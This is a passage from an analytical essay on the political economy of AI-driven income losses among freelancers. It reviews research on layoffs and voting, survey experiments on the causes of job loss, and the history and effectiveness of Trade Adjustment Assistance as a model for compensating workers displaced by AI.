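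But the test covers only some kinds of policy. The comparison counties were in the same state, so if a legislature responded to a plant closing by raising benefits statewide, payments would rise in both groups and the difference would be zero. A new federal program would cancel out in the same way. The test also counts only payments to residents, which excludes a tax break that persuades another company to take over the plant. The result is an average over about 1,500 events, most with a few hundred workers or fewer, so we can learn little from it about the rare closing that becomes national news. The study is good evidence that an ordinary layoff does not bring extra discretionary money to the county's residents, but weaker evidence about whether a series of layoffs could eventually produce a law.

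Small shifts in votes can also matter more when they happen in many places before a close election. *Gone For Good* (Baccini and Weymouth, 2019), a study of manufacturing layoffs and the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016, estimates that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency, if manufacturing layoffs had been 20 to 40 percent lower. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a small share of votes could have decided them. Layoffs could therefore have changed national policy by changing who became president, even if no single layoff brought help to the county where it happened.

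### Changing opinions without changing votes

Hertling and Bisbee tested whether layoffs change individual people's minds by following 2,314 Americans who answered surveys in 2011, 2016 and 2020 and had not moved. Respondents were about 3 percentage points less likely to favor more trade than they had been in earlier surveys when workers within 200 miles had petitioned for trade aid in the previous four months. Overall support for more trade ranged from 54 to 64 percent over the period. The layoffs had no detectable effect on whether people voted Republican or Democratic.

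A 200-mile radius around New York includes Boston, so many of these respondents had probably never heard of the layoffs. Hertling and Bisbee tried many other distances and periods, and found some sign that layoffs within 150 miles in the previous two months moved votes toward the Republicans. With so many combinations, a few would look significant by chance, so this is only a hint that nearby layoffs matter more.

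Their evidence on party loyalty is stronger. Trump made opposition to free trade a main theme of his 2016 campaign. Between 2011 and 2020, the share of consistent Democratic voters who favored more trade rose from 57 to 79 percent, while among consistent Republican voters it fell from 59 to 52 percent. How people voted in 2012 predicted their later views on trade much better than their views in 2011 predicted their later votes. Most people seem to have kept their party and adjusted their opinion of trade to match it. A freelancer may likewise come to dislike AI without voting any differently.

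Even losing a whole job changes few people's politics. *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour* (Upward and Wright, 2024) used British surveys from 1991 to 2021 to compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who did not. Ten years later, those who had lost jobs still earned over 20 percent less. Their support for the governing party fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 32 percent, though the effect lasted for up to ten years. They did not move toward fringe parties, but they were about 3 points less likely to vote in elections held one to three years after the loss, an effect that later faded.

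### The neighbors' votes

If losing a job changes so few people's votes, laid-off workers alone can't explain the shift after a layoff notice. The average event in the Cleveland study's matched sample involved 431 workers, and a county of average size had about 190 fewer Republican votes and 110 more Democratic ones. If the 431 had responded like the British workers who lost their jobs, only about a dozen would have changed their support. The comparison is rough because the British study measures support for the governing party and the Cleveland study counts votes for each party, but most of the people who voted differently had probably kept their jobs.

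A plant closing may turn residents who still have jobs against the president's party. Some are presumably relatives of the laid-off workers, or shopkeepers who depended on them. Others may see the layoffs as a sign of how the economy is doing. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg (2014) proposed that voters judge the national economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, and Baccini and Weymouth use this idea to explain the reaction among residents who kept their jobs.

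Their own results suggest that being similar to the people who lose their jobs can matter more than living near them. Voters punished the governing party more when white workers lost manufacturing jobs than when other workers did, and white voters reacted to these layoffs more than other voters did. White people in areas with many layoffs were also more likely than others to say that the country was on the wrong track. Baccini and Weymouth think these voters saw the decline of manufacturing as a threat to their group's status, which differs somewhat from using it to judge the economy. Under either explanation, a job loss affects votes more when many other people see it as partly their own.

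How much freelancers' losses affect votes could depend on whose fortunes voters consider. If voters look mainly at their neighbors, a copyeditor's loss will affect few votes besides her own, because the people on her street work in other occupations and may not know that she has less work. If they look at people in the same occupation, copyeditors across the country who compare notes online might all conclude that the economy is doing badly, even in towns where everyone else is prospering, though they would still be a small group.

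### What this implies for freelancers

None of these studies isolates freelancers. WARN notices do not cover them, and Kim and Pelc count workers named in petitions, which usually concern employees at a particular firm. Upward and Wright study employees who were made redundant or dismissed. They leave out people whose temporary jobs ended, because those endings are expected, which is also true of the end of a freelance project.

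The roughly one million contractors in arts and media are about 0.6 percent of American workers. In a county with an average share of them, all of them would have to lose all their work within three months to match the smallest event that the Cleveland economists count as sizable. The actual losses have been smaller and spread over years, so a study of county results would probably not detect any effect on votes.

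The freelancers' own votes would not matter much either. An average House district has about 2,300 of these contractors. If all of them responded as strongly as the British employees who lost their jobs, the governing party would lose 50 to 70 supporters per district. A freelancer who lost 15 percent of her income would presumably respond less strongly than someone who lost all of their wages.

By the same calculation, the governing party would lose only 20 or 30 of the workers' own votes if a plant closing put 1,000 people out of work. The difference between plant workers and freelancers therefore lies less in their own votes than in the town around the plant, where other people know about the closing and may vote differently because of it.

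Home foreclosures may be a better comparison for freelancers than factory closings. Each family suffers a large loss, but families lose their homes at different times and often to different lenders. Hall, Yoder and Karandikar (2017), cited by Baccini and Weymouth, found that voters in counties where foreclosures rose more during the Great Recession did not punish or reward the president's party more than voters in other counties did. One study of one recession is not conclusive, but it shows that severe losses can have no visible effect on votes when they reach households one at a time.

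Direct evidence on how self-employed people vote after losing income is hard to find. The closest studies follow people in general as their incomes change. Upward and Wright report that three of these studies found more support for the governing party when people's incomes rose and less when they fell, with effects of under 5 percentage points. One of the three, by Tilley and colleagues (2018), found that changes in personal finances affected support only when people held government policy responsible for them. If the same is true of freelancers, one who blames a slow season or her own prices for losing income would not change her vote because of the loss.

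Freelancers also already differ in their politics. In the Netherlands, self-employed shopkeepers and farmers tend to favor right-wing parties, while self-employed writers and other cultural workers lean left. If American freelancers are similarly divided, losing income might make some want lower taxes and others want access to benefits, so their votes could partly cancel out.

Researchers could learn more from existing data. The British surveys that Upward and Wright used also cover self-employed people and record both income and party support. An economist could compare changes in party support between freelance writers and designers whose incomes fell after ChatGPT's release and similar freelancers whose incomes did not. The sample would be small, so a 2-point shift might go undetected, but a large one would show up.

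## Does it matter to voters that technology is the cause?

Unlike workers whose plant moves abroad, freelancers who lose work to AI are dispersed, and they lose it to a technology rather than a foreign competitor. If voters mind a job loss less when technology causes it, governments might neglect these freelancers even if they were all in one place. Researchers have tested whether the cause matters by describing the same layoffs to all participants and changing only the reason given.

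### One plant closing, six reasons

In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik surveyed 6,355 Americans online for *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020). Most respondents read a news story about an imaginary garment plant that was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk. In the story, a spokesman gave one of six reasons: new technology, falling demand, mistakes by managers, or moving the work to France, to Cambodia, or to Cambodia with an added sentence about labor abuses there. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no job losses.

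Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports. Di Tella and Rodrik dropped the fastest tenth of respondents and those who admitted not paying attention, which left 5,685.

| Story | Do nothing | Help the workers | Restrict imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no job losses | 21% | 68% | 10% |
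| New technology | 13% | 72% | 16% |
| Falling demand | 13% | 70% | 17% |
| Bad management | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| Work moves to France | 12% | 64% | 25% |
| Work moves to Cambodia | 8% | 61% | 31% |
| Cambodia, with labor abuses | 9% | 61% | 30% |

Most figures in the first two columns are calculated from the paper's "persuasion rates", so they could be off by a point. A persuasion rate is the share of people who chose an answer because of a story, among those who would not otherwise have chosen it.

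Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that news of job losses mainly makes people want trade protection, and that stories about trade raise support for it two to three times as much as stories about technology or falling demand. Support for import restrictions rose by between 20 and 200 percent. Support for helping the workers who lost their jobs rose by 10 percent or less, and it fell when the story was about trade.

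But these relative changes start from very different levels. The technology story added about 3 percentage points to a 68 percent majority and 6 points to a 10 percent minority. After reading it, 72 percent wanted to help the workers, more than after any of the trade stories. So having technology as the cause did not make people less willing to compensate workers.

The technology story raised demand for import restrictions, which is odd because a tariff on garments does not stop a factory from buying machines. None of the three answers restricted technology, so anyone who wanted to save the jobs, and not just support the workers afterwards, could only choose the tariff. This may explain the result, and it means the survey may have missed some demand for limits on automation. Because people could choose only one answer, those who switched to tariffs after a trade story may still have favored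 financial help.

Bad management was the only story that produced a statistically significant rise in support for helping the workers, and it hardly changed demand for import restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward the managers, whom a tariff would also have protected. If they are right, voters might rather pay freelancers directly than help the publishers that dropped them.

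The respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and were younger and better educated than the country as a whole. All of them were doing paid piecework by answering, but only 12 percent called themselves self-employed. Of that group, 72 percent chose financial help, compared with 68 percent of full-time employees, a difference that could be due to chance.

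A later experiment also found that people want politicians to act when technology causes layoffs. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked 3,500 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. Demand for politicians to prevent such layoffs was 9 points higher when new technology was replacing the workers than when the company was going bankrupt, and 14 points higher when it was moving production abroad. Only the move abroad made people favor leaders with authoritarian traits. The survey ended in January 2022, before ChatGPT. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) mentions plans to study reactions to AI next.

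### An experiment that would also vary dispersion

In every version of Di Tella and Rodrik's story about a town they call Creekstown, one plant closes and a spokesman explains why. The experiment varies the cause of the job losses but not how dispersed they are. The same is true of the scenario with 1,000 layoffs at one local company.

To separate the two, researchers could describe a loss of $45 million a year in three ways:

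1. One publisher drops 900 illustrators in one city, and each loses $50,000.
2. One publisher drops 900 illustrators across the country, and each loses $50,000.
3. Many clients across the country cut back, and 18,000 illustrators each lose $2,500.

Each version could give AI, cheaper illustrators abroad, or nothing as the cause, which makes nine stories. Respondents would rate several policies separately, including a tax on AI, and say how much money each illustrator should get. If support is low because the losses are dispersed, it should fall from the first version to the third even when AI is the stated cause. If support is low because the cause isn't obvious, naming AI in the third version should restore most of it.

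Such a study is affordable. Researchers would need about 850 people per story, or roughly 7,700 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 70 to 76 percent. Testing whether dispersion matters more for AI than for foreign competition would take about twice as many people, because it requires comparing two differences.

In an experiment reported in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) described a single worker who lost a job to technology, to a foreign worker or to another American. People thought the worker was less at fault when the job went to technology or a foreign worker, and their views about fault partly explained whether they supported unemployment benefits. This is encouraging for freelancers because it suggests that a person can seem deserving without being part of a mass layoff. But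 a freelancer who loses a client to a cheaper American rival may get less sympathy than one who loses a client to AI.

### What people want done about AI

*The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) reports on a November 2023 survey that asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians how governments should respond to AI or to offshoring. Each person read four of 81 scenarios, such as one in which customer service jobs fell by 25 percent while prices stayed the same, and rated five policies from 1 to 5. Retraining rated highest, averaging about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2.

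According to the article, people of every party ranked retraining first, but its figures for Republicans contradict this. Republicans rated immigration restrictions 4.0 on average, higher than retraining, and trade restrictions 3.5, about the same as retraining. The immigration and trade averages may also include people who read about offshoring.

These scenarios resemble freelancers' losses more than a plant closing does, because the jobs disappear across an occupation rather than in one town. Retraining was still popular, so people approve of help even when the losses are not concentrated in one place. But nobody had to choose between policies, and approving of a program does not mean that people would demand it.

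*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, describes an experiment of the same size and design, almost certainly the same survey. Respondents cared at least as much about changes in prices as about changes in employment, and they preferred AI to offshoring. Voters may therefore feel sorry for translators who lose work but still welcome cheaper translation.

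Magistro told Northeastern Global News that people who think AI will replace workers tend to favor immigration restrictions and robot taxes, while those who think it will help workers tend to favor retraining and social insurance. A coalition to compensate freelancers through such programs would therefore need support from many people who doubt that AI does much harm.

Experiments give mixed results on whether exposure to AI makes people want more redistribution. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that job losses from domestic automation moved Americans toward redistribution, while losses from globalization moved them toward limits on imports. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a British experiment with 1,041 adults, found that using generative AI increased support for progressive social policy, even though it did not make people feel more at risk. Anelli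 and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos changed support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. People who see a machine do their own work may prefer restricting the technology to receiving benefits.

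### Widespread worry, little urgency

In May 2026, 68 percent of 1,000 Americans surveyed agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, according to Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026). But in a Fox poll the month before, fewer than 1 percent of people gave an answer about AI when asked to name their top concern. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, takes the Fox figure from an essay by the political scientist Andy Hall, who adds that AI was not among Americans' top 20 issues.

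The two polls are compatible because one asks whether people agree with a statement and the other asks them to name their top concern. Agreeing takes little effort, and some people agree with almost any statement. Naming one top concern leaves out every other worry, and someone who fears losing work to AI might answer "the economy". The true level of concern is probably well above 1 percent, but a politician who reads these polls will still see many issues that voters mention more often.

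Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could turn the worry into action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation. Some first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, in which the politician warned of fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But it did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements reduced their willingness by 3 to 3.5 points.

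About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did. The link came at the end of the survey, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again, and the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

These results help explain why parties have not made AI job losses a central issue. A speech can change what people say they want without making them act. But the statements were about the economy in general and described no victims, so a story about one illustrator whose publisher replaced her might move people more.

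Surveys commissioned for political purposes need more caution. Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters want the government to protect them from AI's harms rather than "hand out checks". ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the survey was meant to find messages that help Democrats. That is a good reason to doubt the survey's summary of public opinion, though ITIF is itself a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports more support for guaranteeing work to people who lose their jobs than for paying everyone a basic income, but a guaranteed job would be of little use to a freelance copyeditor who still has most of her clients.

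### Blaming trade and immigration for automation

Some people who lose work to technology may blame something else. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2021) reports that when a national survey during the 2016 election asked Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Wu also matched about 2,000 workers from the survey with estimates of how easily computers could do their jobs. Workers whose jobs were rated easier for computers to do were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor limits on immigration, even after accounting for education, income, party and attitudes toward other ethnic groups.

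The pattern also held among people in industries that face little foreign competition, which makes it harder to explain as a reasonable fear of imports. Wu concludes that workers blame foreigners for harm that technology causes. This is plausible, but the survey had no question about what had made workers' jobs insecure. People in easily automated jobs may distrust trade for another reason that the controls did not cover.

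Wu's results also apply poorly to freelancers who have lost work to generative AI. Her risk estimates come from Frey and Osborne (2017), who treated creativity as an obstacle to automation and so rated fashion designers as much safer than court clerks. She would probably have counted an illustrator as low-risk in 2016.

Telling people about automation does not seem to make them blame foreigners less. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang in which people who learned how many jobs automation threatened did not change their views on trade and immigration. The Foreign Affairs article cites another study by Wu in which the news that robots threatened jobs made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and Democrats more hostile to trade.

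Freelancers who blame foreign competition may be partly right. An American copyeditor on Upwork bids against people in India and the Philippines, and AI can help those competitors write better English. If she loses a job to one of them, both trade and technology are responsible.

### Why did the client stop writing?

In Di Tella and Rodrik's story, a spokesman gives the reason for the layoffs, but a freelancer usually just stops hearing from a client and has to guess why.

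Suppose that in a normal year 30 of every 100 clients stop hiring a particular kind of writer, because projects end or budgets shrink. Then AI reduces the number who stay from 70 to 60, a fall of 14 percent, which is similar to the early loss of jobs among writers on Upwork. AI accounts for only 10 of the 40 clients who now stop. Even a writer who knew these figures would conclude that any one client who stopped hiring them had probably left for another reason. An economist can detect the extra 10 by comparing thousands of writers, but none of the writers can tell which of their own clients left because of AI.

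The guess she makes may affect what she asks the government to do.

| What she blames | What she is likely to want | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A tax on AI or rules for its use, and perhaps compensation | Workers who watched AI do their main task |
| A weak market | Financial help, or nothing if she expects work to return | The falling-demand story |
| Cheaper rivals abroad | Limits on foreign competition | The stories about France and Cambodia |
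| Herself | Training, or no help at all | People's lower support for benefits when a worker seems at fault |

These are extrapolations, since the experiments mostly asked people about other workers' losses. Freelancers' attachment to their work could also matter. *What is Work For? (2026)* studied roughly 5,700 people in four countries. Those who valued work for its own sake and thought AI was harming jobs in their industry took a more negative view of AI's political effects and wanted more redistribution. Many illustrators and writers probably fit this description, though the study shows only a correlation.

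If freelancers with similar losses guess at different causes, they will not ask for the same policy, and those who blame themselves may not ask for anything. Freelancers are also likely to keep quiet about losing clients, because other clients might take it as a sign of poor work. Their friends and neighbors would then have no reason to connect the losses with AI.

Surveys of freelancers could show how common each explanation is, but the results depend heavily on who answers. For example, a translators' association might have 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 believe they have lost work to AI. It emails everyone a questionnaire about AI, and half of those 1,000 reply, but only a tenth of the other 9,000 do. About 36 percent of the 1,400 replies report losing work to AI, although the true share of members is 10 percent. Open invitations on social media have the same problem, and nobody knows how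 many people saw them.

A better survey would draw names at random from tax records or a freelance website's accounts, including people who had stopped freelancing. It would mention AI only after freelancers had explained any lost income in their own words. Researchers could also ask some former clients why they stopped hiring, which would show how often the freelancers were right about the cause.

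## Who did Trade Adjustment Assistance help, and whom did it leave out?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program for workers who lost jobs to trade, is the longest-running American attempt to compensate people harmed by a particular economic change. Several proposals to help workers who lose jobs to AI would copy it.

### A bargain for freer trade

Lower tariffs make many goods cheaper but put some people out of work. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax those who gained and pay those who lost, leaving nobody worse off. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the American program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, to 1954, when the president of the steelworkers' union proposed something similar to a commission on trade policy. The commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1.

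John F. Kennedy, then a senator, soon introduced his own bill. As president he wanted to lower tariffs, and his promise to aid displaced workers had already helped him win labor's endorsement. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 combined tariff cuts with that aid. Together with unemployment insurance, the new allowance replaced up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training.

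*Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals for the program: easing workers' move to new jobs, compensating them, and reducing political pressure for trade protection. The last goal explains much of the program's history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, Congress renewed and expanded trade assistance alongside laws that reduced tariffs.

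Nobody received Trade Adjustment Assistance in the program's first seven years. The law required that imports resulting from a trade agreement be the major cause of the job loss, and officials read this so strictly that they rejected all 26 early petitions before approving the first ones in November 1969. The Trade Act of 1974 required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, and officials certified 1.3 million workers as eligible between 1975 and 1981.

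Nearly 700,000 of those approvals came in 1980. The next year Congress cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Such a steep fall in one year probably reflected how officials judged the petitions more than why the workers had lost their jobs.

In 1993 Congress extended the program to workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 it added workers at suppliers and created a separate program for farmers. Service workers became eligible only in 2009. Until then, even a staff translator whose company moved her job abroad could not have qualified.

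### Where the program stands now

The program's authorization ran out in June 2021. A more limited version continued for a year, and on July 1, 2022, the Labor Department stopped investigating new petitions. Workers certified before then keep a lifetime right to training. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the example of 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 and can still request training.

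Congress provided about $790 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance for 2017 but $47 million for 2026, and the administration has requested less than $29 million for 2027. Most of the 2027 request would keep local offices ready to serve people who may never apply. The program had 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023, according to the fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024).

Some members of Congress want to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists 29 sponsors, all Democrats, for a House bill introduced in March 2026. The bill was still in committee in September. A Senate bill would extend the program to the end of 2031 (U.S. Congress, 2025). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. For now, Americans who lose their jobs to imports cannot get a new certification.

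### How a petition worked

Suppose an American software company employed five translators for its manuals and also bought translations from a freelancer who worked at home. If the company had moved all this work to India in 2015, the five employees could have used Trade Adjustment Assistance in four steps.

1. **Filing.** Within a year of the layoff, somebody sent a petition to the Labor Department. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, calculates that groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions, employers 36 percent, and unions and state job centers 13 percent each. The form asked for little more than names, addresses and phone numbers, as Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, explain.
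2. **Investigation.** The department gave the petition to one of its 20 to 30 investigators, who had to gather the evidence. They questioned the employer, the union and the firm's customers, and could subpoena company records. They looked for one of three things: imports had reduced the firm's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or it did business with another firm that trade had hurt in one of these ways.
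3. **Certification.** Approval covered everyone laid off from that workplace during a period of about three years, including people who had not signed the petition.
4. **Claiming.** Each worker then applied for benefits at a local job center. The median payment was about $7,500 a year for training, plus $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits for people who stayed in training. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive wage insurance, which made up part of the difference.

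Trade Adjustment Assistance largely avoided Olson's free-rider problem. Nobody had to persuade thousands of colleagues to contribute, because three people could get benefits for a whole factory by filling in a short form, though all three had to come from the same firm.

The freelancer would have failed at the first step. The software company was her client, so she was not one of its workers, and she could not have formed a group with two other freelancers who had lost different clients. If the five employees had won certification, it would not have covered her, even though she had lost the same work for the same reason. She also had no unemployment benefits to extend.

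| Step | Employee, work moved to India | Employee, replaced by AI | Freelancer, replaced by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File as part of a group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Link the loss to trade | Yes | No | No |
| Have unemployment benefits to extend | Usually | Usually | No |

Renewing Trade Adjustment Assistance in its old form would not help translators replaced by AI, whether they were employees or freelancers. Adding AI to the program's list of accepted causes of job loss would help the employees but not the freelancers.

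### Leased workers and farmers

The Labor Department extended some certifications to leased workers, who worked for a staffing agency but under the certified firm's control. If the software company had hired a sixth translator through an agency, the petition could have covered her too. The exception did not cover independent contractors, because they had no employer.

The farmers' program went further by covering people who work for themselves, as most farmers do. Under its original rules, producers could claim up to $10,000 a year if the Department of Agriculture found that their product's national average price had fallen below 80 percent of its average over the previous five years and that imports had contributed importantly to the fall. A later version paid up to $12,000 to producers who completed training and drew up business plans. Congress stopped funding the program in the early 2010s.

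A shrimp fisherman could qualify while he was still catching shrimp and selling them for less, much as a freelancer may keep translating at lower rates. So Congress has found a way to compensate self-employed people who lose part of their income for a particular reason.

It would be hard to apply the same method to translators because no official series records what freelancers charge for a page of translation, whereas the government already tracked farm prices. The 80 percent threshold was also so strict that, even if it had applied to earnings, the early drop of about 15 percent among writers on Upwork would not have met it. Farmers also had far more political influence than translators.

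### How many workers received help

Between 1974 and 2016, petitions covered an estimated 8.2 million workers, and officials approved about 5.2 million of those workers, or 63 percent. The fact sheet's figure of more than 5 million workers "served" since 1974 probably refers to these approvals, because many approved workers never claimed benefits. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of workers offered benefits took them. If that rate held for the whole period, between 16 and 28 of every 100 workers covered by petitions used the program.

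Even those numbers leave out workers for whom nobody filed a petition. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance covered an average of only 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

Politics affected who applied. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, studied more than 36,000 petitions filed between 1990 and 2007. They measured each legislator's attitude toward the program from votes and floor speeches, and compared districts that faced similar competition from China. Where legislators were more hostile, fewer workers petitioned and fewer received benefits, even among districts represented by the same party.

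The pattern was strongest for petitions that workers filed themselves, without a union or employer. It was stronger where local media covered the legislator more closely. People in districts with supportive legislators also searched Google more often for information about the program. Kim and Pelc conclude that workers were less likely to hear of the program, or to think it worth trying, when their representatives disparaged it. Districts with hostile legislators could differ in other ways, but differences in general demand for government help would not easily explain the results, because searches about Social Security did not follow the same pattern.

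Many workers used other programs instead. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised trade assistance in an area by only $0.23 per resident, compared with $8 for disability benefits. Kim and Pelc used the addresses on petitions to locate trade assistance more accurately, and found an increase 1.7 to 3.3 times as large, which is still less than a dollar per resident.

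Trade Adjustment Assistance did not reliably reach even the concentrated job losses Congress designed it for. Factory workers had a much better legal claim to it than freelancers, but most of those who lost jobs to trade did not enter training.

### Was the retraining worth its cost?

In every decade, critics called the program a failure. Unions nicknamed it "burial insurance" because it paid workers after their jobs were gone, while business groups and conservatives thought it wasteful. The 2012 evaluation, which compared participants with similar unemployed workers who did not use the program, seemed to support the critics. Four years later, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up the pay they missed while training. The evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

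That estimate has two weaknesses. The workers lost their jobs shortly before the Great Recession, so many participants finished training when few firms were hiring, while those who skipped it could look for work earlier. Workers who chose training may also have had worse job prospects to begin with, in ways the researchers could not observe.

Hyman avoided the second problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to more lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to stricter ones. Suppose one investigator approves 80 percent of petitions from furniture factories and another approves 50 percent. Petitions go largely to whoever is free, so the two groups of workers should be similar. If the lenient investigator's workers earn an average of $15,000 more over ten years, the extra 30 approvals per 100 workers explain the difference, and each approval is worth $50,000.

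The percentages in this example are invented, but $50,000 is close to Hyman's actual result, which is based on about 300,000 workers. Workers whose petitions were approved gave up roughly $10,000 of income during training. They then earned more than similar workers whose petitions failed, partly because more of them had jobs and partly because their wages were higher. The earnings gap shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), a later version of the paper, reports the same main results.

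The method assumes that investigators affected workers only by approving or rejecting their petitions. Investigators also differed in speed, but Balcazar and Lee found no link between an investigator's tendency to be slow and the outcome of petitions, so this should not distort the comparison much.

For freelancers, the more important gap in the data is that Hyman's earnings records leave out self-employment, because they come from employers' unemployment insurance filings. A worker who became a freelancer after losing a factory job would appear to earn nothing. If workers whose petitions failed were more likely to start working for themselves, the comparison would exaggerate the program's benefit. The sample also consists mainly of workers from rural, stand-alone manufacturing plants, so the results are a poor guide to outcomes for illustrators in Los Angeles.

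Even at face value, the gains were not enormous. Hyman estimates that the program returned between 0 and 9.1 percent a year on the money spent. He considers this a lower bound, partly because many approved workers never used the benefits. The evidence at least contradicts the claim that retraining was useless.

But the program sometimes retrained workers for jobs that would not last. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common target occupations included medical assistant and nursing aide, but also office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, which are now among the easier jobs to hand to AI. A program for people displaced by AI would face the same problem sooner, since several generations of AI models can come out during a two-year course.

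Wage insurance does not require predicting which occupations will grow. Leibenluft reports a study in which Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and below the program's minimum age of 50. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned $18,000 more over four years. The extra taxes they paid and the lower unemployment payments covered the program's cost. Similar schemes in Canada and Germany have had less encouraging results.

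### Did compensation reduce opposition to trade?

Supporters of Trade Adjustment Assistance wanted it to reduce demands for tariffs as well as help displaced workers, and there is some evidence that it reduced those demands where workers got help. In another paper, which Leibenluft summarizes, Kim and Pelc used 25 years of data and found fewer requests for tariff relief from counties with a stronger record of successful petitions for assistance. Rejected petitions had no such effect. If the pattern only reflected counties that were good at paperwork, rejected petitions should have gone with fewer requests too.

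Margalit similarly found that compensation reduced the president's loss of votes from trade-related job losses. The political scientists Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You also found that counties with higher approval rates for Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016.

Slow help could be politically harmful. The law originally gave investigators 60 days to decide on a petition, and later 40, but in 2009 the average decision took 153 days. Balcazar and Lee found that counties whose petitions happened to go to slower investigators shifted toward Trump in 2016. The shift was larger where unions were more active, probably because members told each other about the delays.

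### Copying the program for AI

The best-known proposal to adapt the program is Automation Adjustment Assistance, outlined by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning. Anthropic published it in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), among ideas that do not necessarily represent the company's position. Mittal and Manning suggest starting with about $700 million a year, roughly what the trade program used to receive, and adjusting the amount as AI displaces more or fewer workers. If the new program had to grow, a tax on AI-related revenue at very large companies could pay for it.

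The trade program typically spent about $22,500 a year on each person in training. At that rate, $700 million would support around 31,000 trainees. If the government instead divided the money among the million or so contractors in arts and media, each would get about $700. The sum would be a reasonable start if AI displaces tens of thousands of workers a year, but not if it displaces millions.

The tax on AI would fund the program better than annual appropriations. Congress could let the trade program shrink or expire whenever legislators disagreed about trade, whereas revenue from the tax would rise as companies used more AI. Wilson expected policies that tax a few large companies to help many scattered workers to need a determined political champion.

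Automation Adjustment Assistance would also lack the bargain that created Trade Adjustment Assistance. Kennedy needed Congress to vote for lower tariffs, so unions could bargain by withholding their support. AI companies needed no such vote, but they do want other things from government. In the same document, Anthropic asks for faster approval of data centers and power lines, and legislators could demand help for workers in return.

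Leibenluft warns against treating aid as a bargaining chip, because even small fixes to Trade Adjustment Assistance had to wait until larger disputes were settled. He is right that this did damage, but the program might never have existed without the bargain, and it expired when there was no new trade deal to attach it to.

### Proving that AI was the cause

Imports and offshoring leave evidence. Customs officials count goods as they cross the border, an investigator can ask a factory's customers whether they now buy from a foreign supplier, and a company that moves production to Mexico has a plant there. There is no comparable evidence when a client translates a document with a chatbot. The client may have bought the software months earlier for another purpose, and the bill for it does not show whose work it replaced.

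AI also tends to replace part of a job. A company that uses AI to work faster may later cut staff because sales fall, and it could honestly name either cause. Employers may also misreport the cause, crediting AI to impress investors or denying its role to avoid bad publicity. OnLabor, a labor law blog, describes an order by New York's governor to add a checkbox to layoff notices where employers indicate whether AI was responsible. This is an easy way to collect information, but a program that paid benefits based on it would need some way to verify the answers.

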